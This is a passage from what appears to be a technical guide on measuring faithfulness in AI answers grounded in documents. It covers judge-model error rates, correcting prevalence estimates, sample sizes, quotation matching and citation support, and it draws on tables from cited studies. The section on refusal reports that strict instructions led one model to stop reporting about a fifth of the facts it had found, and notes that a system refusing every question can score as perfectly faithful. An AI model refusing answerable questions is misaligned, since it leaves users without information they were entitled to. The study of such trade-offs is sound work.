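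|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

Judges' errors could also explain the correlations. One false alarm turns the minimum to 0 but lowers the mean only a little, so inaccurate judges could produce this pattern even if people applied the strict definition perfectly. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many errors the judges would have to make to explain the result, then checked 492 sentences by hand. Every judge made fewer errors than that, although the check covered only 25 summaries per benchmark.

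The case for the mean is still weaker than the table suggests. The mean beat the minimum for all five judges on only two benchmarks, AggreFact-Other and HaluEval. On AggreFact-Other, the margins of error overlap. In HaluEval, ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated summaries, so the labels largely reflect how each summary was produced and are weak evidence of how people judge summaries.

The check by hand is better evidence. It confirmed that 61 of 78 flagged sentences were real errors in summaries that the benchmarks treated as faithful. Such errors do get through, sometimes in large numbers, but the check doesn't measure how often annotators average across claims. A builder can avoid the problem by having people label each claim and using a program to derive the label for the whole answer.

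### Letting people review the judge's objections

If human labels contain errors, a judge that disagrees with them may be right. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check summaries from two older benchmarks. Two people then reviewed 41 cases from one benchmark and 100 from the other in which the models and the original label did not all agree. The reviewers could see the original label and each model's verdict, along with its reason and the words it flagged.

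When both models disagreed with the original label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from the first benchmark and 55 of 63 from the second. Across the two benchmarks, the reviewers agreed with the models in 43 of the 44 cases where both flagged a hallucination that the original annotators had passed, but in only 27 of the 40 where both cleared a summary that the annotators had marked as hallucinated.

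This could mean that annotators overlook small errors that a model can then point out, or that people readily accept an objection when shown the exact words and a plausible reason. The study can't separate these explanations, because the reviewers never judged the cases without the models' reasons. The reviewers were also two of the paper's authors, used their own definitions of hallucination, and settled remaining disagreements by a vote in which the two models had two of the five votes.

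Having a judge look for missed errors is still an easy way to improve a test set. A reviewer can limit the judge's influence by labelling the disputed claim before seeing the judge's reason. Reviewing some cases where the judge and the annotators agreed would also show whether they make the same mistakes. Atasoy and colleagues assumed that the original label was right whenever the two agreed.

### Testing the judge model

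A judge's sensitivity is the share of unfaithful answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of faithful answers it passes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two.

Most detectors did little better than guessing on *FaithBench*. The best, Ragas with GPT-4o, had a balanced accuracy of 62.3 percent, and most of the others scored between 50 and 59 percent. *FaithBench* also analysed the errors of 13 detectors. For nine of them, over 70 percent of the errors were unwanted hallucinations that the detector had missed. Scores were low partly because the test used summaries on which several of these same detectors had disagreed.

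In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), Tamber, Bao and colleagues improved on this with a method called FaithJudge. Each *FaithBench* article has ten summaries. When the judge evaluates one, its prompt also contains the other nine, written by other models, along with their human labels, the marked spans and the matching parts of the source. These examples can show the judge where models go wrong on that article and how strictly the annotators applied their rules.

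With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0 percent. On the same data, o3-mini without labelled examples reached 68.8 percent, so the examples added about 15 points. These results are not directly comparable with the 62.3 percent figure, because Tamber and colleagues left out the grey cases and combined the annotators' labels differently. The table shows how FaithJudge classified all 750 summaries.

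| Human label | Summaries | Flagged by FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 | 322 (81%) |
| Questionable | 67 | 38 (57%) |
| Benign | 84 | 34 (40%) |
| Consistent | 203 | 27 (13%) |

The first and last rows give a sensitivity of 0.81 and a specificity of 0.87. Adding more labelled examples to the prompt raised sensitivity and slightly lowered specificity.

The method suits a system with a fixed document and recurring questions, because the builder can label a few answers to each common question once and use them to judge later answers. A new question has no labelled answers to use as examples. The gain may also be smaller for question answering. On that part of *RAGTruth*, FaithJudge's balanced accuracy was 85.4 percent, against 81.6 percent for a standard prompt.

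Anyone adjusting the judge's prompt should use one part of the test set for this and another to measure the judge's errors. Otherwise the prompt may fit peculiarities of the answers it was adjusted on, making the measured accuracy too high.

### Reasoning when false alarms must be rare

When most answers are faithful, even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. If 20 of 1,000 answers are unfaithful and a judge wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 980, it produces 49 false alarms and at most 20 correct flags. A system that blocks or rewrites every flagged answer would then be acting mostly on faithful ones.

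Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, tested whether reasoning helps judges under this constraint. They flagged an answer when the probability a model assigned to the verdict "unfaithful" exceeded a threshold. They raised the threshold until no more than 1 percent of faithful answers were flagged, then counted how many unfaithful answers the model still caught. The table gives averages for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, over six sets of document-grounded answers.

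| Measure | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the ordinary threshold | 81.4% | 85.8% |
| Unfaithful answers caught, at most 1% false alarms | 51.8% | 39.2% |
| Unfaithful answers caught, at most 3% false alarms | 61.6% | 62.0% |
| Unfaithful answers caught, at most 5% false alarms | 65.6% | 69.1% |

Reasoning made the judge more accurate overall but worse at the strictest setting. Chegini and colleagues attribute this to the model's probability moving towards 0 or 1 as it reasons, even when it is wrong. Its mistakes then look as certain as its correct verdicts, so a higher threshold can't filter them out.

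The results behind these averages vary widely between datasets. On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, reasoning raised the share caught at the 1 percent limit from 26.6 to 70.6 percent. Averaging the scores from the two modes, which the researchers recommend, caught 79.2 percent. On *RAGTruth*, the model caught less than 15 percent at that limit in either mode.

These are 2025 models, and a newer judge may behave differently. The order of the two modes could reverse between a false alarm limit of 1 percent and a limit of 3 percent, so a builder should test the judge at the rate the system can tolerate. This requires a model that exposes its probabilities. In related tests on unsafe content, asking the model to state its confidence was a poor substitute, and on several datasets this method caught no unsafe content at the 1 percent limit.

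### One checker, several tasks

A checker's accuracy on one kind of text may not carry over to another. Fischer and colleagues score their assistant's answers with MiniCheck, the small trained checker, partly because it runs on the group's own computers, so unpublished work stays there. They validated it on *RAGTruth*, which contains summaries, answers to questions, and descriptions written from business records.

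Huang and Lane found that a larger version of MiniCheck scored 0.74 for finding hallucinated sentences in summaries but only 0.47 in answers to questions about a supplied text. A builder who saw only the first score would greatly overestimate how well the checker works on question answering.

Part of that gap may come from the F1 score itself, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct. The second share depends on how common errors are. For example, if half of all sentences are wrong, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 has an F1 of 0.86, and 94 percent of its flags are correct. If 5 percent of sentences are wrong, only 46 percent of the same judge's flags are correct and its F1 falls to 0.58. In this collection, people had marked about 29 percent of the words in the summaries as hallucinated, compared with 4 percent in the answers.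 Sensitivity and specificity, measured separately for each task, give a fairer comparison.

### Correcting the judge's count

The share of answers that a judge flags is usually not the share that are unfaithful. The judge misses some errors and raises some false alarms, and the two rarely cancel out. If *p* is the true share of unfaithful answers, then:

share flagged = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

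Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. Suppose a judge flags 12 percent of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07/0.75, or 9.3 percent.

Out of 1,000 answers, about 93 are unfaithful, and the judge flags 75 of them. It also wrongly flags 45 of the 907 faithful answers, for a total of 120 flags. More than a third of the flags are false alarms, so the flagged answers need checking before a builder treats them as errors.

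The corrected rate is very sensitive to specificity when errors are uncommon. If the builder measured the specificity of 0.95 on 200 faithful answers, the true value could easily be 0.92 or 0.98. The corrected rate would be 5.6 percent at 0.92 and 12.8 percent at 0.98, so it is worth labelling plenty of faithful answers as well as unfaithful ones.

A judge with good balanced accuracy can still be useless for measuring a low hallucination rate. A judge with the specificity FaithJudge had on *FaithBench* would flag about 13 percent of answers even if all were faithful. If it flagged 12 percent, the correction formula would give a negative rate. *FaithBench* consists of hard cases, so the judge should raise fewer false alarms on ordinary answers, but finding out how many requires testing it on ordinary answers. The correction works only if the judge has the same error rates on the test set as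 on the answers it later scores.

### How many answers to label

A rate from a sample is uncertain even if every label is right. For a rate *p* in a random sample of *n* answers, the usual 95 percent margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If 18 of 300 answers are unfaithful, the rate is 6 percent and the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 300) = 0.027, or about 2.7 percentage points. The true rate is probably between 3.3 and 8.7 percent. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers, or about 1,200.

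Correcting for a judge's errors widens the margin of error. If the 12 percent flagged in the previous example came from 300 answers, its margin would be 3.7 points. The correction divides this by 0.75, so the corrected rate of 9.3 percent has a margin of about 4.9 points. Uncertainty in the judge's sensitivity and specificity would widen it further.

When the sample contains no errors, the formula wrongly gives a margin of zero. A common rule of thumb for this case is to use 3 divided by the number of answers as the upper limit on the error rate. If none of 300 answers is unfaithful, the true rate could still be up to about 1 percent, which may be too high for answers about drug doses.

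A small sample is rarely enough to tell two good systems apart. If one system gives unfaithful answers 6 percent of the time and another 4 percent, each in its own sample of 300, the margin of error on that 2-point difference is about 3.5 points. Giving both systems the same questions helps, because the builder can then compare them only on questions where one was faithful and the other was not. If the first system alone failed on 11 questions and the second alone failed on 5, the comparison depends on those 16 questions, and an 11 to 5 split could easily be due to chance.

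These calculations also assume that the answers are independent. Ten answers to the same question, or ten claims from the same answer, tend to share the same mistake, so they provide less information than ten separate cases. With 300 answers to label, one answer to each of 300 questions usually provides more information than ten answers to each of 30.

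## Checking quotations and what they support

Quotations are the only part of an answer that a builder can check without a judge model. Ordinary code can compare a quoted passage with the source document in milliseconds, without a labeled test set. However, the comparison only shows whether the words are in the document, not whether their meaning supports the claim beside them.

An answer can pass one check and fail the other. The altered quotation would fully support the claim that late books cost 20 dollars a day, but the library never wrote those words. A system might also tell the member that she can keep a renewed book for six weeks, and attach the library's real sentence about renewals. That quotation is exact, but it doesn't give the length of a renewal.

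### Finding the quoted words

A matching program can try the following steps in order and stop at the first success:

1. Search the cited section for the quotation, character for character.
2. Remove differences of form from both texts and search again. The program converts capitals to small letters, runs of spaces and line breaks to a single space, and the different styles of quotation mark and dash to one standard form.
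3. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, split it there and search for each piece, in the original order.
4. If every search fails, reject the quotation.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, applied rules of this kind to quotations from clinical guidelines. Their second step also removed the reference numbers, bullets and table markup that interrupt the guidelines' sentences. This step made little difference for Claude Opus 5, which copied 99.5 percent of its quotations exactly. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied 44.8 percent exactly, and another 23.9 percent matched after the second step.

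Each relaxation can let errors through. Deleting punctuation instead of standardising it makes "2.5 mg" and "25 mg" identical. A search that ignores word boundaries will find "available for loan" inside "unavailable for loan".

Ellipses are riskier still. The quotation "Overdue books cost ... 5 dollars per book" passes the third step because both pieces occur in the library's rule in the right order, but the omission turns the maximum fine into a flat charge. Zhang and colleagues ignore pieces shorter than ten characters, so their check would also miss a short invented piece between two ellipses, such as a dose. A builder who allows ellipses should restore the missing words before anyone judges what the quotation supports.

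### The danger of approximate matching

Many programs can score how similar two strings are and accept any pair above a threshold. This allows for the harmless slips that models often make. In *Listening Between the Lines* (2025), a study of podcast transcripts, a model listed the key phrase "looking forward" where the transcript has "look forward". The study also found worse errors. To justify labelling a passage as legal, the model listed "law", "regulation" and "court", none of which were in the passage.

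A high threshold can still miss an altered quotation. The one that has "dollars" where the library's rule has "cents" matches the rule in 15 of its 16 words, or 94 percent, so it passes a 90 percent threshold. It also passes if characters are compared instead, because changing "cents" to "dollars" takes six single-character edits in a 75-character sentence, for a similarity of 92 percent.

A 95 percent threshold would reject this quotation but not a longer one with the same kind of error. If the 40-word quoted answer gave the loan period as 31 days instead of 21, it would still score 97.5 percent, because the score depends only on how many words differ, regardless of how harmful the change is.

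Approximate matching is still useful for finding the passage that a faulty quotation probably came from. In *TimeStampEval*, McCammon (2025) searched automatic transcripts of speeches in the US Congress for quotations from the official record. The two texts legitimately differ, for example where one has "U.S." and the other "United States". Approximate matching first narrowed a transcript of about 2,800 sentences to a short extract, and a language model then located the passage within it. This was 4 to 50 percentage points more accurate than having the model search the whole transcript, and the average cost of a correct result fell from 5.5 cents to less than half a cent.

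McCammon recommends plain matching, with no language model, when a quotation should be identical to its source. If a quotation doesn't exactly match the fixed document, a program can use approximate matching to find the nearest passage and highlight the differences, but it should still reject the quotation. If the program silently replaced "dollars" with "cents", it would correct the quotation but leave any accompanying claim based on the wrong figure unchanged.

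### How often models misquote

Most recent models copy accurately when the prompt requires it. In *Verifiable by Construction*, eleven of the fourteen models each had at least 94 percent of their quotations pass the matching steps, and every quotation from Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed. The other three, all small models, had lower pass rates: GPT-4.1 mini (66 percent), Claude Haiku 4.5 (69 percent) and GLM-4.7-Flash (79 percent).

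Results can be much worse when the prompt is less explicit. Chen and Ou (2026), in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, had models draft education plans for children with special needs. Each plan had to quote the parents' concerns. The test used only ten interviews, all synthetic, and ignored differences in spacing.

| Model | Quotations found word for word |
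|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38 of 40 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 34 of 36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13 of 32 |

Ignoring punctuation as well raised GPT-5.4's total to 19, so most of its failures were differences in wording. The prompt asked for concerns drawn from the parents' own words but did not require exact copying. GPT-5.4 reached 97 percent on the clinical guidelines, where the prompt required exact copying. The difference in instructions probably explains much of that gap, although the language and type of text also differed.

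Training also increased the share of exact quotations. With the same output settings, 7 of a small model's 28 quotations were exact before training on 582 worked examples, and 17 of 21 were exact afterwards. On a further 55 synthetic interviews, the best version copied 107 of 120 quotations exactly.

A quotation can also be false even though every sentence in it is exact, if the model joins sentences from different places. Suppose a library's minutes contain these sentences:

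> The committee discussed a fee for renewals. It decided against one. It then approved longer loans for students. The change starts in May.

Joining the first and last sentences suggests that a renewal fee starts in May. A checker that searches for each sentence separately will accept the joined quotation, so a checker should search for the whole quotation and allow gaps only where the model has marked them.

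### Altered quotations in news answers

In February 2025 the BBC published a test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. It gave the four assistants access to its website, asked them about the news, and had its journalists review the answers. According to Nieman Lab, 13 percent of the quotations the assistants attributed to BBC articles were altered or absent from the article.

The BBC then repeated the exercise with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of the same assistants. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12 percent had significant problems with the quotations. The rate was 20 percent for Gemini and 4 percent for Copilot, which used the fewest quotations.

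The fall from 13 to 12 percent is not evidence of improvement, because the first figure is a share of quotations and the second is a share of answers. An answer can contain several quotations, and the second figure also leaves out problems that the journalists considered minor. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with significant problems of any kind fell from 51 to 37 percent, but those figures aren't limited to problems with quotations. The first round also used paid versions of some assistants.

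Both studies tested assistants from 2024 and 2025 that searched the web, so their rates are a poor guide to how a current model will quote one supplied document. Their examples are more useful because they show how much the consequences of altering a quotation can vary.

| Assistant's quotation | Actual wording |
|---|---|
| "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000" | "can't afford to have savage pay cuts of up to £8,000" |
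| "stupid trade war" | "It's a very stupid thing to do" |
| "EU membership criteria remain unmet" | "EU membership criteria are not up for negotiation" |

Exact matching would reject all three quotations. The first roughly keeps the trade union leader's meaning but puts a paraphrase in quotation marks. In the second, the assistant seems to have presented other news outlets' summary of Justin Trudeau's remark as his own words. The third replaces a statement of principle about Türkiye's membership with a judgement that the country has failed to meet the criteria.

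The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) lists four kinds of quotation error: fabricated words, altered words, the wrong speaker, and copied words without quotation marks. Searching the source for the quoted words catches only the first two. ChatGPT, for example, correctly quoted a description of a minerals deal as "balanced and fair" but attributed it to Volodymyr Zelensky instead of his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. A checker must also compare the named speaker with the source to catch this error. A program that checks only marked quotations misses unmarked copying, but the copy measures described earlier can reveal it.

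### Following a claim from quotation to support

*Verifiable by Construction* (September 2026) tests whether exact quotations support the claims beside them. The researchers took 74 subsections from four US guidelines on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. GPT-4o-mini wrote 222 questions, three about each subsection. Of the three, one asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss a treatment or finding with a patient.

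DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the fourteen models, selected the relevant guideline sections once for each question. The researchers then gave the same text to all fourteen, so differences in search could not affect the comparison. The prompt asked for two or three short sentences, with a short word-for-word quotation after each clinical claim. A program checked the wording of the quotations, and DeepSeek V4 Flash then judged whether they supported the claim, seeing only the question, the claim and its quotations.

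A "claim" in this test is a whole sentence containing at least one checkable clinical statement. It counts as fully supported only if the quotations cover every point in it. The table gives the share of claims that passed each stage for seven of the models.

| Model | Has a quotation | Has a verbatim quotation | Fully supported by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
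| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% |

The small models at the bottom lost many claims because they quoted inaccurately or not at all. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 quoted almost perfectly, and most of the claims they lost failed at the last stage, which checks whether the quotation supports the claim. In one example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. Its quotation confirmed the dose and the purpose but didn't include when to start.

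The judge also sorted the shortfalls by kind, using some of the departures described earlier.

| How the claim exceeded its quotations | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 | All fourteen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added a detail | 347 | 98 | 2,725 |
| Inflated strength | 40 | 14 | 293 |
| Inflated scope | 9 | 9 | 115 |
| Turned an association into a cause | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| Total | 401 | 122 | 3,145 |

Added details account for 87 percent of the total. Only two claims from all fourteen models contradicted their quotations.

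### Missing evidence or invention

In this test, an added detail is one that the quotation lacks. It may not be a hallucination, because the guideline may contain it in a sentence that the model read but didn't quote. To find out, the researchers gave DeepSeek V4 Flash each partly supported claim with an added detail, along with every section the model had read, and asked it to copy out the missing support. A program then checked that the copied text appeared in those sections.

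The search found support for 316 of 345 such claims by Claude Opus 5. Its own quotations fully supported another 244, so 560 of its 658 claims, or 85.1 percent, had support. GPT-5.4's share rose from 75.6 to 92.7 percent. Most of Claude Opus 5's failures therefore came from leaving out evidence rather than inventing claims.

The remaining 98 claims by Claude Opus 5 deserve a closer look:

- In 54, the claim overstated its quotation, for example by turning a cautious recommendation into a firm one. The search did not cover these.
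- In 29, the search found no support for the added detail.
- Thirteen had no verbatim quotation.
- In two, the quotation supported nothing in the claim.

Some of these may still be faithful to the guidelines. But the researchers don't report having people check whether the recovered passages supported the claims, so 85.1 percent could be too high.

People who cite sources also make mistakes. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, cite two checks of published research. One found that 81.2 percent of 3,347 citations in psychology journals represented their sources accurately, and the other found errors in 25 percent of 250 citations in leading science journals. Both checks compared an author's statement with the cited paper, so their results are more comparable to the 85.1 percent figure than to the 37.1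 percent figure, though only loosely.

### How firm the figures are

Two of the researchers independently labelled 70 claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. Their agreement with each other was 0.853 on Cohen's kappa, and their agreement with the judge was 0.858 and 0.810. In every disagreement with the judge, the judge gave the claim less credit than the person did. The judge had been prompted to choose the lower verdict when undecided.

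Of the 30 claims that the judge marked partly supported, one annotator considered four fully supported and the other annotator considered five fully supported. If the same share applied to both models, the proportion of fully supported claims would rise from 37.1 percent to about 46 percent for Claude Opus 5, and from 75.6 percent to about 79 percent for GPT-5.4. This rough estimate from 30 cases suggests that the judge's strictness does not explain the gap between the two models.

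The gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 also appeared with other judges. Among claims with a verbatim quotation, GPT-5-mini rated 38.9 percent of Claude Opus 5's claims and 76.3 percent of GPT-5.4's as fully supported. Grok 4.3, a stricter judge, rated 29.6 and 64.1 percent as fully supported, respectively. The models' ranking is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

Claude Opus 5 also wrote longer sentences, which contain more details to support. More than half of its quoted claims had at least 35 words, compared with 29 percent of GPT-5.4's. If Claude Opus 5 had written the same mix of lengths as GPT-5.4 but kept its own success rate at each length, about 45 percent of its quoted claims would have had full support instead of 38 percent. Length therefore explains only about 7 points of the 39-point gap.

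The prompt was also partly responsible, because it asked for a "short" quotation. The researchers changed that one instruction to require a passage supporting every point in the claim. Claude Opus 5 rose to 54.0 percent and GPT-5.4 to 88.2 percent, and the models' quotations became 27 percent longer overall. Claude Opus 5's gain is closer to 13 points than 17, because its three runs with the original prompt averaged 41.2 percent. GPT-4.1 mini fell from 13.2 to 8.3 percent because it attached quotations to fewer claims.

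The researchers acknowledge that these conditions were favourable, because every question came from a passage that answered it. Questions with no answer in the guidelines might lead to more invented content.

### The right case but the wrong page

In legal writing, a relevant source can easily be mistaken for a supporting one. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, reproduces an error from a real court filing. The filing cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* correctly, but the passage it quoted about a lawyer's duty to monitor compliance does not appear in the opinion. A text search would reveal this immediately, but the general idea is familiar from related decisions, and a lawyer who recognised it might not think to check.

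Verma then tested whether models can detect a citation that doesn't support the statement it accompanies. Verma took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and changed either the case or only the page number. Fourteen model configurations received the passage along with the text of the cited page, or of the whole document if the citation gave no page.

| Change to the citation | Caught in court opinions | Caught in briefs |
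|---|---|---|
| Replaced with an unrelated case | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Same case, different page | 37–61% | 52–83% |

When the models missed a wrong page, it was usually because the page discussed the same topic. Reasoning helped, but GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort still missed 40 percent of the wrong pages in court opinions and 18 percent in briefs.

Models that caught more errors often raised more false alarms. In court opinions, GPT-4o caught 61 percent of the wrong pages but flagged 35 percent of the valid citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37 percent of the wrong pages and flagged 4 percent of the valid citations. Telling models to verify support on the cited page improved detection by 10 to 28 points in court opinions, but it also increased false alarms.

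The labels are imperfect because a different page of the same case may also support the statement. Three legal analysts agreed with 84 to 88 percent of the labels in a small sample. Labeling errors at that rate are too few to explain why several models missed more than half of the wrong pages.

The test concerns whole pages, so it doesn't measure how well models judge short quotations, but it does suggest requiring a quotation as well as a page number. Code can then confirm the quotation's wording and location, and the judge can focus on the relevant sentence.

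### Exact quotations that mislead

An exact quotation can still omit a condition. In the library's rules, the words "A loan can be renewed once" come just before the reservation condition. If a system quotes only those words for the claim "You can renew your loan once", the quotation matches the rules and fully supports the claim, but the member gets the same wrong advice as in the drifted answer.

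The procedure in *Verifiable by Construction* cannot catch this, because its judge is given the quotation without the surrounding text. A high support rate under that procedure shows that a reader can verify the claims from the quotations, but it doesn't guarantee that the claims are faithful to the guidelines. To check faithfulness, the judge also needs the full sentence and the surrounding text, as in any other claim check.

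Accurate figures can mislead in the same way. In one answer in the EBU toolkit, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. Both numbers came from the source, but only 29 of the events had enough data for a conclusion. The answer implies that climate change intensified 11 percent of the events, but it intensified 86 percent of those with enough data.

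Missing information about the speaker can also change how a reader interprets a statement. Perplexity attributed a remark about Zelensky's clothes to a "commentator" without mentioning that the speaker was a cousin of the US vice president. Copilot took a politician's praise of NATO from an interview and presented it as fact. In an example from the main EBU report, Gemini answered a serious question about Elon Musk by quoting a radio segment without mentioning that it was satire.

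A single document can also contain sentences that mislead when quoted out of context. A staff handbook may include a superseded rule for comparison, an employee's question, or an example of what not to do. A sentence copied from any of these will match the handbook exactly, so the checker also needs the section heading and, where relevant, the speaker and the date.

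## Weighing fluent paraphrase against strict quotation

Answers made up only of exact quotations are easy to check, but they may be long, awkward or beside the point. Rewording the document lets a system fit its answer to the question but risks changing the document's meaning. Choosing between the two approaches requires measuring fluency and usefulness as well as faithfulness.

### Scoring fluency and usefulness

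The most direct measure is to ask people. Worledge and colleagues had annotators rate each answer's fluency and perceived utility on scales from 1 to 3. Annotators lowered the fluency score for misprints, incoherent sentences and abrupt transitions. They based the utility score on whether the answer addressed the question concisely and in a suitable style. The utility is only "perceived" because the annotators often lacked the knowledge to check the content, so a convincing wrong answer could get full marks.

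Ratings also depend on which other answers the rater sees. Worledge and colleagues first collected ratings in two batches, and the average scores for quoted answers differed between them. The annotators seemed to be adjusting their standards to the other answers in each batch, so the researchers repeated the ratings with all the systems together. For the same reason, fluency scores of 2.6 in one study and 2.4 in another are weak evidence of which system reads better.

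Errors of meaning can lower a fluency rating too. In *Have Your Text and Use It Too!* (2020), crowd workers rated the fluency of short texts on a seven-point scale. One text included the grammatical but absurd phrase "has a runway length of Shehbaz Sharif", and the researchers suspected that raters treated such errors as poor fluency. On three datasets, the model's texts scored higher than those written by people, perhaps because the model kept to common phrasing that raters like.

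*Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation* (2025) describes a simple way to judge fluency and meaning separately. Raters scored fluency before they saw the reference text, then compared the meaning with it. For document-grounded answers, a builder can show raters the answer alone first, then the source document.

An assertive style can also hide errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared the errors that crowd workers found with those the researchers found. The crowd workers noticed a smaller share of the factual errors in more assertive texts. A single overall rating may therefore favour an answer that drops the document's hedges, because it sounds surer and its errors are harder to spot.

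In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers and chooses the better one. This avoids having to define what a score of 2 means, but it only ranks the answers, and both may be poor. Comparing seven systems in every pairing also requires 21 choices per question. *Faithful Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation through Cycle Training* (2023) used pairwise comparisons to rank fluency and counted factual errors separately. One of its examples gives the length of a locomotive as 17068.8 meters instead of millimeters. The sentence is fluent, so only the error count would catch the mistake.

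Judge models can do either task at little expense, but they reproduce the preferences in their instructions. According to *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), some evaluations of factual question answering instruct both people and judge models to favour specific answers, without accounting for the loss of correctness. Under such instructions, "you can keep a renewed book for six weeks" scores higher than an admission that the library's rules don't give the length of a renewal. The builder should state in the judge's prompt that such an admission is useful when true, and should test the judge against human ratings.

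Perplexity needs no rater at all. It measures how predictable a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*)

Here *n* is the number of tokens and each *p* is the probability the model assigned to a token given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Lower values mean more predictable text, which researchers often treat as more fluent.

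Predictable text isn't always good text, however. A sentence repeated three times is very predictable, while a rare drug name raises perplexity without making a sentence clumsy. If most contracts have a notice period of 30 days but the one in the document is 20, an answer that wrongly gives 30 may even get the better perplexity score.

Perplexity can also be erratic. Long and colleagues used it to compare ways of prompting models to copy from a text. With one of their baseline prompts, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity was 26 and 47 on two datasets but averaged 134.8 across all three, so it must have been about 331 on the third. The answers on that dataset are unlikely to have read that much worse, and a few strange outputs could have caused the jump.

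Other automatic scores have similar limitations. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) reports that people noticed a model became less fluent after researchers edited it, but a score based on entropy, a measure of how varied the wording is, did not detect the change. Automatic scores are useful for finding garbled output in a large collection, but human ratings should decide which system reads better.

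### Refusing to answer and copying everything

A useless system can score high on faithfulness. A system that refuses every question makes no claims, so its claim precision is 0 divided by 0, which an evaluator may count as perfect or leave out of the average. A system that pastes the whole handbook into every answer has a claim precision of 1.0, and its completeness is also 1.0 whenever the handbook contains the answer. An evaluator can detect the refusals by measuring completeness, but needs a measure of usefulness or length to detect the copying.

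Refusal is a practical problem because builders often tell models not to make things up. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, tested the effect of that instruction on long texts. They inserted invented facts into Honoré de Balzac's novels, so that models could not answer from memory, then gave each model a 30-question quiz. One prompt asked for the most logical answer or a reasonable inference. The other added strict instructions, such as to say "I don't know" if the answer was not in the text. The table gives the percentages at each model's maximum text length, first for the ordinary prompt and then for the strict one.

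| Model | Stated facts found | Correct inferences | Avoidance of invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 89 → 72 | 88 → 68 | 73 → 90 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99 → 97 | 92 → 94 | 84 → 87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99 → 97 | 98 → 99 | 86 → 86 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 → 67 | 48 → 48 | 78 → 77 |

The strict prompt greatly improved ChatGPT-5-mini's result in the last column, but the model also stopped reporting about a fifth of the facts it had previously found. DeepSeek-V3.2 became slightly more careful and still reported almost all the facts it had found before, and the instruction barely affected the other two models. Some models therefore refuse answerable questions under some instructions, and a builder has to test for this.

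The effect was also much smaller on shorter texts. Averaged over all lengths, ChatGPT-5-mini's rate of finding facts fell by 6 points and its rate of avoiding invention rose by 16, which many builders would accept. The heavy losses began above about 160,000 tokens, the length of a long book, so a few pages of library rules should cause much less trouble. The exact figures warrant some caution because the grader, GPT-5-mini, had in effect the same name as the model it was marking.

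A report on a system should therefore include at least claim precision, completeness, the share of answerable questions the system refused, and a usefulness rating. Average answer length is easy to add and reveals excessive copying.

### Five kinds of answer in one experiment

The most thorough comparison of quotation and paraphrase is the 2024 study by Worledge and colleagues, which measured usefulness, citation support and how long people needed to check an answer. The researchers compared five kinds of answer and made a version of each answer in every kind.

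| Kind of answer | Relation to its sources | How the researchers made it | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | Source passages and nothing else | Listed the snippets containing the chosen quotations | 236 words |
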